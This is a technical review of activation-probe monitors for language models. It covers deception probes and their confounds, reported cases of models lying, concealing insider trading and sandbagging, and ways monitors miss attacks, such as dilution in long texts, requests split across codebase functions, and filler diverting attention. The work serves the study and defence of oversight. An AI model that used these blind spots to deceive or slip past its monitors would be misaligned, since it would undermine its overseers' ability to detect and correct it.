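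Probes did better on long replies when they were trained on long replies rather than short answers. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, training only on short trivia answers lowered AUROC on long replies by about 0.10. When probes trained on long replies were tested on trivia, the drop was less than 0.05.

The labels themselves contain many errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted false details in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as false. If one item in five were false, about 44% of the "false" labels would be wrong. Some factual errors also have no clear boundaries. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year are both real, and the mistake may lie in connecting them to the person. In such cases, the labelling process sometimes marks the whole phrase.

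Harm can be even harder to mark than a false date. Li and colleagues labelled every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, including words that would be harmless elsewhere. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that token labels like these are expensive and subjective, and teach monitors to react to keywords. Fang, Chen and colleagues had people mark where the harmful content began in 300 replies. Two monitors trained on token labels, including Li and colleagues' monitor, tended to flag harm too early.

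Keywords may not be the only reason for early alarms, because Li and colleagues deliberately trained their monitor to use information about the whole reply when scoring each token. An early alarm may therefore be a forecast based on the user's request. Such a forecast could help block harmful replies, but it makes the alarm's position poor evidence of where the harm begins.

Fang and colleagues used only whole-text labels. They took the activations of an existing safety classifier, recorded the maximum of each sparse autoencoder feature over a text, and kept the 32 features that best separated safe texts from unsafe ones. This monitor's alarms began close to where people had marked the harm. Its average F1 on replies was 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best monitor trained on token labels. That lead came almost entirely from one of the three test sets. On the other two, Fang and colleagues'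 monitor was 0.2 points ahead of the best token-trained monitor and 3.4 points behind it.

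## Deception: a behaviour with no fixed length

A deception may have no definite first and last token, whereas a wrong date has both, even if labellers disagree about which tokens they are. A language model selling a flood-damaged car could mislead the buyer with one word, with a long, flattering description, or by never mentioning the flood.

### From one word to a whole conversation

| What the model does | Concept extent | Where a trace might appear | Pooling it would favour |
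|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "No" when the buyer asks about water damage | 1 token | At the word and just after it | Maximum or a short window |
| Exaggerates the car's condition for a paragraph | About 100 tokens | Faintly, at many of those tokens | Mean, or a window of about 100 tokens |
| Describes the car accurately but leaves out the flood | No false tokens | Throughout the reply, or only where the flood should have come up | Mean in the first case, maximum in the second |
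| Steers the buyer away from an inspection over six messages | Six messages, mostly true | Throughout, if the network keeps representing the plan | Mean over all the model's messages |

A false statement occurs at a specific point in the text, while an intention to deceive may last for the whole conversation, including the parts that are true. The same deception can involve both. If the network represents the intention throughout, averaging activations across tokens could detect it even when the only false word is "No". If the signal appears only at the false word, averaging over a long reply will dilute it.

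The training data largely determine which of these a probe learns to detect. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on identical sentences that followed either honest or deceptive instructions, so the probes could learn only a state. But such an instruction is likely to leave a lasting trace, and a model that deceives without being told to may not have one.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested deception probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The prompts gave the model a fact and a motive to hide it, but no instruction to deceive. Probes on the last token of the prompt had a balanced accuracy of 0.530. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on deceptive replies and the accuracy on honest replies, so guessing would score about 0.5. Probes on the reply's tokens reached 0.934.

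The probes therefore found little sign of an intention to deceive before the model began to write. The model may not have settled on deception by then, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Another language model had labelled the replies by whether their content was deceptive, so the probes on the reply may have detected that content rather than an intention.

Even so, activations at the last token of the prompt had some connection with deception. Luikham took the difference between the average activations at that token for deceptive and honest cases, then subtracted it from the model's activations as it wrote. The average omission score fell from 49.7 to 14.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. A difference between averages can point in a useful direction even if individual examples overlap too much for a probe to classify them.

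An intention to deceive may also arise partway through a model's reasoning. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They put the models in five situations where deception gives them an advantage, including a card game with bluffing, a used-car sale and a job negotiation. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how many of the completions ended in deception.

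In 16% to 58% of the deceptive cases, depending on the model, a single sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points. The first such jump came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. If the intention then lasts until the reasoning ends, it covers about 40% of the tokens, so averaging over all the tokens keeps about 40% of its signal. A short request in a codebase is diluted far more.

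In the other cases, the chance of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the start. Merrill and Srivastava also checked only 14 or 15 points in each chain of reasoning, so they may have missed some jumps. Even when the model's likely behaviour jumps, the change may not be readable in its activations. Classifiers that used activations predicted the jumps in unfamiliar situations with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71, while classifiers that used only the words were close to chance.

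The token mask can also exclude the moment when the model forms an intention to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests a deception probe that averages scores over the final answer and ignores the reasoning. This probe could detect an intention formed during the reasoning only if some trace of that intention remained in the activations during the answer.

### Liars' Bench and a score far below chance

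Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on more varied lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as containing 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when not under pressure to lie. On most datasets, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions performed near chance at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies.

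Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried to find out why probes do so badly on it. Published in July 2026, their study used four of the datasets:

- In the convincing game, the model has to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In gender secret, a fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender.
- In harm-pressure choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it can answer correctly.
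- In harm-pressure knowledge report, the model denies knowing the answer to such a question.

Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They trained the probes on single tokens but scored each test reply by its average activation, so the assumed extent changed from one token to a whole reply. The table shows results for logistic regression on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, at 20% and 66% of the network's depth. Recall is the share of lies the probe flagged.

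| Dataset | AUROC, 20% depth | AUROC, 66% depth | Recall, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The recall of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because the threshold was low for that dataset. If the scores of lies and honest replies are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.84 that catches 99% of lies also flags about 82% of honest replies.

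### Why dilution can't explain an AUROC of 0.13

Dilution could account for the recall of 0.00, because averaging can pull every lie below a fixed threshold. It can't account for the AUROC. Suppose lies score D higher than honest replies on average, and both groups have a standard deviation of σ. For normally distributed scores,

AUROC = Φ(D / (σ√2)).

Dilution shrinks D towards 0, so it can lower the AUROC only as far as 0.5. An AUROC of 0.13 requires D = −1.6σ, which means honest replies score much higher than lies. Reversing the sign of the probe would give an AUROC of 0.87, so averaging has preserved a signal that separates the two groups well.

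Chance is not a plausible cause either. The benchmark's own mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on the knowledge-report data from Llama 3.3 70B, which include 139 lies. With that many lies, a probe that ranked replies at random would usually score between 0.43 and 0.57. On Gemma 2 27B, Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe scored 0.35, which is less extreme but still below chance.

These lies also leave little room for dilution. In "I do not know the answer.", the false statement fills the whole reply.

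Averaging token scores can reverse a ranking if honest and deceptive replies differ in length. Suppose a probe scores the first token of every reply at 6 and all other tokens at 0. "I know the answer." has five tokens and a mean of 1.2, while "I do not know the answer." has seven and a mean of 0.86. Averaging therefore ranks every honest claim of knowledge above every false denial.

But Moustafa and colleagues found the same problem with a follow-up probe, which doesn't average the reply. It reads the last token after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prewritten "No". At the deeper layer, its AUROC was 0.12 on the knowledge-report data. This suggests a confound, something other than lying that differs between the lies and the honest replies.

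### When the lie is a denial

The wording of the replies is the most obvious candidate explanation for the probe's AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of the 139 Llama lies deny knowledge, while most of the honest replies do not. A rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scored denials lower than claims of knowledge would reverse that ranking and get about 0.08, so the wording would be enough to explain the probe's result.

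Moustafa and colleagues suggest a deeper explanation, that the network represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Their results are compatible with this, but a probe that responds to the wording would produce the same reversal.

Al Zami and colleagues' other tests support the simpler account. They had Llama play honest and deceptive characters, and used the difference between the average activations for the two as a direction for detecting lies. At layer 20, this direction had an AUROC of 0.148 on the knowledge-report data. Adding characters who falsely deny knowing things improved the result, but the direction built from these characters flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether or not it was true.

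They then kept only replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer.", 78 of them lies and 112 honest. These replies all have the same length and wording, so neither can raise or lower the probe's score. At Llama's middle layer, random directions often did at least as well as the best direction based on characters.

A different direction did work on some models. Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same denials after all of them and compared the average activations over the denials. The resulting direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Activations averaged over a reply can therefore indicate that it is false, even when an honest reply has the same wording. The direction may partly reflect the type of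 question, though, since a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time.

Changing the layer also removed the reversal, with pooling unchanged. At Llama's middle layer, a mean-pooled probe trained like the benchmark's ranked the knowledge-report lies well but still flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

### What the ceiling of 0.93 shows

Moustafa and colleagues estimated how well a probe could do by training one on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. Its AUROC averaged 0.93 over the four datasets and two depths. It read the same follow-up token as the follow-up probe, so it differed from the reply-averaging probes in both token position and training data.

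The other results help separate the effects of these two changes. The ordinary follow-up probe, trained on other data, averaged 0.41, while the logistic probe on the averaged reply got 0.47. Moving to the follow-up token therefore didn't help by itself, but training on the right dataset at that token raised the average by 0.52.

They did not train a probe on the averaged reply within each dataset. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* did this for ten datasets, some from Liars' Bench, and got an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine. So averaging is not a major obstacle when the training data match the test data.

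A high ceiling doesn't prove that the network represents lying itself, because a probe trained within the knowledge-report data can learn the wording instead. Its AUROC of 0.95 at the deeper layer is only slightly above the 0.916 achieved on Llama using wording alone.

Wrong labels can also cause low scores. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the harm-pressure choice data from Llama, and the checker's answers differed from the answer key for 34% of the lies and 13% of the honest replies. If the key is wrong, a reply labelled as a lie may not be one. The checker can also be wrong, but errors on this scale might explain why the ceiling for that dataset was only 0.75 to 0.82.

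A fine-tuned model may not hold the belief that it supposedly hides. Cooney and colleagues tested a model from Liars' Bench that was meant to believe the user was male and keep this secret. It assumed the user was male in 49% of its answers to new questions where gender mattered. A model that firmly held the belief would not show it in every answer, but a model that had only learned to recite a denial would not be lying, so no pooling rule could detect a lie.

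### Role-play, likelihood and compliance

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for confounds directly. They collected 8,916 replies by having three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant. That definition is open to dispute, because a model playing a character may not be deceiving anyone.

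A probe can separate these replies just by recognising the character's system prompt. To prevent that, the researchers also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. They then built three further tests in which truth goes against another property:

- For likelihood, a game rewards wrong answers until the model finds them more probable than right ones.
- For the character's belief, the system prompt describes someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 = 13.
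- For compliance, the system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight earlier probes and, in the last row, for von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
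|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The answers in the compliance test are only a few tokens long, and the DolusChat probe reads just one of those tokens. Its AUROC is 0.032, which means it almost always ranks lies below honest answers, so a probe can separate the two without long text or averaging.

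The last two probes both read the marker that ends the assistant's turn, at the same layer. The main difference is that the new probe was also trained on examples in which the system prompt orders a wrong answer, to separate obedience from truth. This raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. An increase was expected, since the examples were designed for this purpose, but the change also helped with the characters. The improvement was especially large on Gemma 4 31B, where the score with the same character prompt rose from 0.215 to 0.988.

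Compliance might also contribute to the reversal in Liars' Bench. Safety training discourages models from helping with hazardous questions, so denying knowledge may look more compliant than claiming it. A probe that treats compliance as honesty would then rank the lies as honest. This is speculative, because von Klinski and colleagues did not test those data or Mistral. The confound also varies between models. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama and 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B.

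### Different directions for different lies

Probes may also fail because networks represent different kinds of deception in different directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) always pooled by averaging over the assistant's reply. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested them on three other datasets. In two, a model trades on inside information and may then conceal it, and in the third, the model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

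| Test data | Trained on role-play | Trained on the test's own kind of data | Trained on role-play, with selected directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.832 |

On the remaining dataset, in which someone asks the model to confirm what it did, the role-play probe already scored 0.874. The selected directions were 13 or 14 of the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Yoo and Skapars chose them using labelled examples from the test data, so the last column shows what is possible, not what a monitor would achieve. But the weights still came from role-play, and the pooling was the same. The averaged activations therefore contained the information, but the original probe gave weight to the wrong directions.

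*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tried to match probes to kinds of deception. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write instructions for 16 kinds, including white lies, exaggeration, concealment and bluffing, and trained a probe on each. A general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Picking the best of the 16 for each dataset raised this to 0.797. On questions where the model is under pressure to lie about known facts, a better-matched instruction raised the score from 0.374, which is below chance, to 0.697.

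Choosing the best probe on the test data exaggerates such gains. In a fairer test, the researchers generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the general probe for 12. The directions therefore differ, but they overlap a good deal. The scores of the probes for white lies and exaggeration were strongly correlated, although an exaggeration can run much longer than a white lie. This correlation is weak evidence about extent, however, because the researchers trained all 16 probes on the same short factual statements.

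Luikham compared two kinds of deception that differ more clearly in extent: fabrication, which puts false words in the reply, and omission, which need not. Probes trained on uninstructed deception correctly identified 93% of fabrications and 77% of omissions, so probes can detect an omission even when the reply contains no false words. They may partly be detecting style, since a reply that leaves something out may be vaguer. The judge that labelled the replies also sometimes counted a reply as an omission just because it didn't repeat every detail.

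Probes trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the omissions, though they classified nearly all honest replies correctly. The positions were the same, so the change in training data caused the drop. If dilution were the main problem, the probes should have detected fabrications at least as often as omissions, because fabrications contain false words.

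Moustafa and colleagues' results also depend on the kind of lie. At the deeper layer, training on fabrications worked best for the convincing game, and training on omissions worked best for both harm-pressure datasets. Training on all three kinds together was never best. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

Training a probe on more examples of one kind of lie can make it transfer worse to other kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. Transfer held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined. With 3,000 examples, AUROC on the harm-pressure choice data was near chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

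### Experiments that change only how a probe reads

Very few researchers have changed only the pooling or span of a deception probe. The clearest result comes from Von Klinski and colleagues, who moved a probe from the last token of true and false statements to the end-of-turn marker, in both training and testing. On the characters with false beliefs, its AUROC rose from 0.628 to 0.900. The marker comes after the whole statement and is the same in every reply, which may make its activation easier to compare across replies.

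That gain is as large as many gains from better training data, so position can matter a lot. But the confound remained, since the compliance score rose only from 0.070 to 0.164.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that token choice explained only 0.6% of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B and 0.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. But it compared only five options: the first 5 tokens of the reply, the first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, and the formatting tokens. None took a maximum or used a window that could move to wherever the deception occurred. The probes also learned from instructions that precede the reply, so the choice of tokens may have mattered little.

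Bajwa and Poesio compared the mean with the last token, and which did better depended on how they fitted the weights. In a 2025 benchmark, Parrack and colleagues also compared ways of combining token scores, and used a "deception dilution" dataset to show that probes rely on spurious cues. None of the other studies here varies the length of a deception within an otherwise fixed reply and then compares the mean, the maximum and a window. We therefore know little about how often deception probes miss lies because of the lies' length.

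Results on related tasks don't show which pooling rule is best for deception. *Pooling Attention* (2025) compared pooling rules for classifying political claims written by people. The maximum was best for three language models, the mean for two and the minimum for one, with accuracies of only 50% to 53%. Fujikawa and Sato compared the maximum with the mean on false statements by language models. The maximum did worse in 9 of 12 settings when they pooled raw activations, but better in all 12 when they first computed learned features at each token. The best rule for deception may likewise depend on what the probe pools.

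A mismatch of span can also affect the threshold. Apollo Research reported that its deception probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scored each reply by the mean of its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores in ordinary replies. With a threshold based on reply means, the probe caught 73.2% of lies in the Roleplaying data.

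The mistake raised the detection rate, although one might expect it to fall because scores for single tokens vary more than averages and so are more extreme. A few short replies with high averages may have caused the rise. A short reply counts as much as a long one when the threshold comes from reply averages, but it contributes few tokens when the threshold comes from a pool of all tokens.

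## Building and testing a monitor when the length is unknown

Nobody knows in advance how long a deception or a harmful request will last, so a monitor with a single window length will miss some cases. One remedy is to try many window lengths at once.

### Scanning at several lengths

A multiscale scan averages the token scores over windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and more tokens, then looks for the most surprising average. Short windows are noisier than long ones, and a text contains more of them, so the scan has to adjust for both. If harmless tokens have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, it works as follows:

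1. Multiply each window's average by √w/σ, where w is the number of tokens in the window. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1 at every length.
2. Subtract √(2 ln(n/w)), where n is the number of tokens in the text.
3. Keep the largest result and compare it with a threshold.

Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, explains the subtraction by counting windows. A text has n/w non-overlapping windows of length w, and the highest of that many independent noise scores is close to √(2 ln(n/w)). Overlapping windows share most of their tokens with these, so including them hardly raises the maximum. The subtraction compares each window's score with the highest noise score expected at its own length, so a long window doesn't have to exceed the highest noise score among single tokens.

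A trace that adds d to each of w scores has a standardised average of d√w/σ. Setting this equal to the noise maximum gives the smallest detectable shift,

d = σ√(2 ln(n/w)/w).

For a text of 1,000,000 tokens:

| Length of trace | Noise maximum, in standard deviations | Smallest detectable shift per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 5.3 | 5.3σ |
| 16 tokens | 4.7 | 1.2σ |
| 1,024 tokens | 3.7 | 0.12σ |

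Real limits are higher. Walther and Perry (2020), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, simulated sequences of this size and looked for the shift that a scan catches 80% of the time, with false alarms on 10% of sequences that contain only noise. The simple penalty did poorly on the shortest traces. Their results imply that it needs a shift of 7.0σ to catch a single observation, because chance variation among the long windows pushes up the threshold for everything. They prefer a slightly larger penalty for long windows,

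√(2 ln[(en/w)(1 + ln w)²]),

where e is about 2.718. This brings the limits to 6.3σ for one observation, 1.4σ for 20 and 0.18σ for 1,000. A scan with no penalty would need 0.20σ for 1,000 observations, so at this size the penalty itself improves the limit by only about a tenth. Most of the benefit comes from including long windows at all.

### The cost in false alarms

Powers of 4 from 1 to 262,144 give ten window lengths. If each length has its own 1% false-positive rate, the scan as a whole could flag up to 10% of harmless texts. Allowing each length only 0.1% keeps the total at or below 1%. For single tokens in a million-token text, that raises the threshold only slightly, from 5.6σ to 6.0σ, so it is practical to scan all ten lengths instead of guessing the right one.

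A window half or twice as long as the trace still works well, so window lengths spaced by a factor of 4 are close enough. The scan doesn't need to start a window at every token either. Under Walther and Perry's rule, 16-token windows start and end only at every 4th token, and 1,024-token windows only at every 258th.

The penalty assumes normally distributed noise. Köhne and Mies (2025) proved in *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* that it can fail when the noise is zero at some positions and normal at the others. Probe scores that stay flat apart from occasional spikes would resemble this. If only one token in ten has a nonzero score and the overall standard deviation is still σ, the highest of a million noise scores is about 15σ, compared with 5.3σ for normal noise. Köhne and Mies divide by a penalty instead of subtracting one. This works for more kinds of noise, but only if the threshold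 is high enough to allow for the extremes.

Measuring the thresholds is safer. Walther describes a "blocked" scan that groups windows of similar length and gives each group its own threshold and share of the false alarms. To set these thresholds for a probe, developers could run the scan on many harmless texts and record the highest average at each length.

Correlated scores make long traces harder to detect. Enikeeva, Munk and colleagues (2019), in *Bump detection in the presence of dependency*, showed that the smallest detectable shift grows by a factor of √((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between neighbouring scores in the simple model used earlier. At r = 0.7 the factor is 2.4, which raises the smallest detectable shift for a 1,024-token trace from 0.12σ to 0.28σ. A 16-token trace is too short for the full effect, so the smallest detectable shift rises from 1.2σ to about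 2.5σ.

The scan must also standardise each average by its actual spread. If it assumes the scores are independent when they are correlated with r = 0.7, the highest standardised 1,024-token average in a harmless text will be about 8.8 instead of 3.7, and the scan will flag nearly everything. Enikeeva and colleagues assumed that both the length and the correlation were known, and left open whether the limit rises further when they are unknown.

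Averaging doesn't remove topic differences either, and a 0.1σ offset between topics would nearly match the 0.12σ limit for 1,024 tokens. Statisticians have studied multiscale scans for more than two decades, but apparently nobody has published a test of one on activation probes.

### Evidence that builds up over turns

In a long conversation, each turn may look only slightly suspicious. Averaging the turns' scores doesn't help, because four turns that each score 0.5 still average 0.5. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) reports this problem in a monitor that searches for suspicious text patterns. Five of nine handwritten attacks matched a pattern on every user turn but scored between 0.3 and 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7.

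A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, applied one to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. After each user message, a small network converts an activation into a risk r between 0 and 1. The monitor takes the log-odds Λ = ln(r/(1 − r)) and updates a running total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), with G₀ = 0.

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Suppose κ is −2 and every turn of an attack has log-odds of −0.5, or a risk of 38%. Each turn adds 1.5 to the total, so an alarm set at 5 goes off on the fourth turn, even though every turn looks more likely harmless than harmful.

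Because the total resets at zero, it always equals the largest sum over all possible starting points, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes. The designer therefore doesn't have to assume when the attack began or how long it has lasted, but does have to assume a strength, because turns that score below κ never raise the total.

Yan and colleagues' system also simulates how a doubtful conversation might continue. On their main benchmark, the full system caught 88.7% of attacks and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without the cumulative sum, it caught 93.8%, flagged 13.8%, and raised alarms earlier. Accumulation reduced both detections and false alarms, but a higher threshold on single turns might have done the same. Comparing the two methods at equal false-positive rates would settle this.

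Conversations on that benchmark averaged about 5 turns, so the results are weak evidence about long ones. The κ used for these results could cause trouble in long conversations. If a harmless turn adds zero on average, chance alone makes the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of turns. The usual κ is halfway between the harmless and harmful averages, which pulls the total back towards zero during harmless stretches.

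A fixed κ is also suitable only if harmless scores stay level. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked probe scores for states such as impulsivity through ten-turn conversations with eight models. The impulsivity score rose by 0.64 standard deviations, including about 0.5 standard deviations between the first two turns. A cumulative sum with κ set from first-turn scores would gain about 0.5 on every later turn and reach at least 4.5 by the tenth, even if the user's intentions never changed.

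One solution is to compare each score with scores from the same point in harmless texts. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this for 64-token windows, using word probabilities and repetition rather than activations. *NeuroFilter* (2026) instead probes the change in activations from one turn to the next.

### Accumulating evidence token by token

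*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how many tokens pass between the start of a false passage and the alarm. Its detectors used text features and word probabilities, not activations. Among the false passages they caught, a linear detector that judged each token separately took 31 tokens, a nonlinear one took 18, and a network that accumulated evidence took 11 to 13. Most of the reduction in delay came from better token scores, and about a quarter came from accumulation.

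Every detector caught fewer than a third of these passages at a rate of one false alarm per 100 harmless tokens. That false-alarm rate is far too high for a monitor. The replies averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, about 70% of harmless replies would trigger at least one.

Any monitor that checks repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate ran again after every new observation. It raised a false alarm on 67% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 75% in another.

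Some sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over a text of any length. *E-valuator* (2025) applies one to scores for the steps of an AI agent's work. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, the test divides the probability of the scores so far in failed runs by their probability in successful runs. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. With α = 1%, the threshold is 100, and a successful run has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching it. The guarantee is exact only if both probabilities are known, and estimating them from data weakens it.

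Dilution can also affect this test. Suppose the test treats every token of a harmful text as harmful, and each harmless token lowers the logarithm of the ratio by 0.01. After 1,000 harmless tokens the logarithm is −10, so a harmful passage has to raise it by 14.6 to trigger the alarm, compared with 4.6 at the start. A cumulative sum avoids this by resetting to zero whenever it would turn negative, but it will raise a false alarm if a harmless text goes on long enough.

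### Asking the model to gather the evidence

Appending a question to a text can make the network collect scattered evidence in one place. If the text ends with "Does the passage contain violence?", the model has to predict "Yes" or "No" as the next token. To do that, it must use attention to bring the relevant information to the final position, where a probe can read it.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. Their probes looked for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. With few labelled examples, a last-token probe with the question present generally did best, and this was also where adding the question improved that probe most. With plenty of examples, taking the maximum of sparse autoencoder features did about as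 well.

Comparing the model's own "Yes" and "No" predictions was a strong baseline that needed no labels. The probes could beat it with enough training data, especially on false answers. Probes with the question also worked fairly well on other languages after Tillman and Mossing trained them on English texts.

The amount of computation depends on where the question goes. Suppose a monitor checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of harm, with a 30-token question for each. If the questions come only at the end, the model processes the conversation once and then 300 more tokens. If each question also comes before the conversation, the model processes the whole conversation ten times, which is more than 10,000 tokens. Putting the question in both places helped only slightly. Tillman and Mossing also rewrote each conversation as plain text before asking, which requires a second pass over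 it that Anthropic's suffix probe avoided.

One objection is that the question changes what the probe measures. The probe may detect a judgement that the network formed only because of the question, rather than something it would have represented anyway. That is fine for detecting violence in a text, but it is weak evidence that a model represented deception while writing.

Tillman and Mossing consider this possibility and point out that the sparse autoencoder method, which can only combine information already present at the tokens, did about as well, so the question may not have added new knowledge. But their tests didn't include intentional deception, and deception probes on Liars' Bench scored below chance even with a follow-up question. They also warn that a model might learn to treat the question as a signal to hide its own unsafe output, which can't happen with a probe that adds no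 text.

Asking the model a question also doesn't guarantee that the evidence will reach the token where the model gives its verdict. In the *LongGuard* tests, harmless filler drew that token's attention away from the unsafe passage.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade runs a cheap probe on every prompt and an expensive language model on a small share of them. Kramár and colleagues label a prompt harmless if its probe score is at or below a lower threshold and harmful if it is at or above an upper one, and they use Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide.

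Anthropic escalates suspicious cases rather than those with middling scores. In the first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.), a small language model passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The later system uses a linear probe as the first stage and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those it escalated.

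McKenzie and colleagues escalated the cases closest to the probe's median score to a larger model. That made sense in their tests, where half the conversations were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the median case is plainly harmless, so this rule would waste compute on cases that don't need a second check.

The second stage can't correct a miss by the first, because it never receives the text. Suppose a probe escalates 90% of short attacks but only 5% of attacks hidden in long texts, and the larger model recognises 95% of the attacks it receives. The cascade catches 86% of the short attacks and less than 5% of the long ones. Even a perfect second model would catch only 5% of the long ones. The pooling rule therefore matters as much in a cascade as in a probe used alone, although the first stage can use a much lower threshold.

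A probe that misses an attack at first may still detect it later in the same conversation. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a harmful question across functions in a codebase and ask the model to reassemble it. The pieces look harmless in the prompt, but the attack often becomes detectable once the model puts them together in its reply. Developers can also send a small random sample of unflagged texts to the larger model, which is the only way to find out what the first stage of a cascade misses.

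### A test by length and place

Kramár and colleagues varied where they placed the harmful requests in their long prompts, but published one miss rate for all the places. A fuller test would vary length, place and total size separately:

1. Collect passages that contain the concept, with lengths of about 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. Check that the probe detects them on their own.
2. Insert each passage at the start, middle and end of harmless texts, for totals of about 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 tokens.
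3. Make a matching set with harmless passages of the same length and subject. Otherwise the probe may simply react to the abrupt change of topic.
4. Run the network once on each text and apply every token mask and pooling rule to the same activations.
5. Set thresholds on separate harmless texts, once for short texts and once for each total length. Report results with both.
6. Report the false-negative rate for every combination of passage length, place and total size, along with the false-positive rate at each size.

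Three passage lengths, three places and three sizes make 27 combinations. With 100 texts in each, a measured false-negative rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Storage can be a problem, since the activations for a 200,000-token text take up about 1.6 gigabytes at 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. For a linear probe, saving one score per token is enough.

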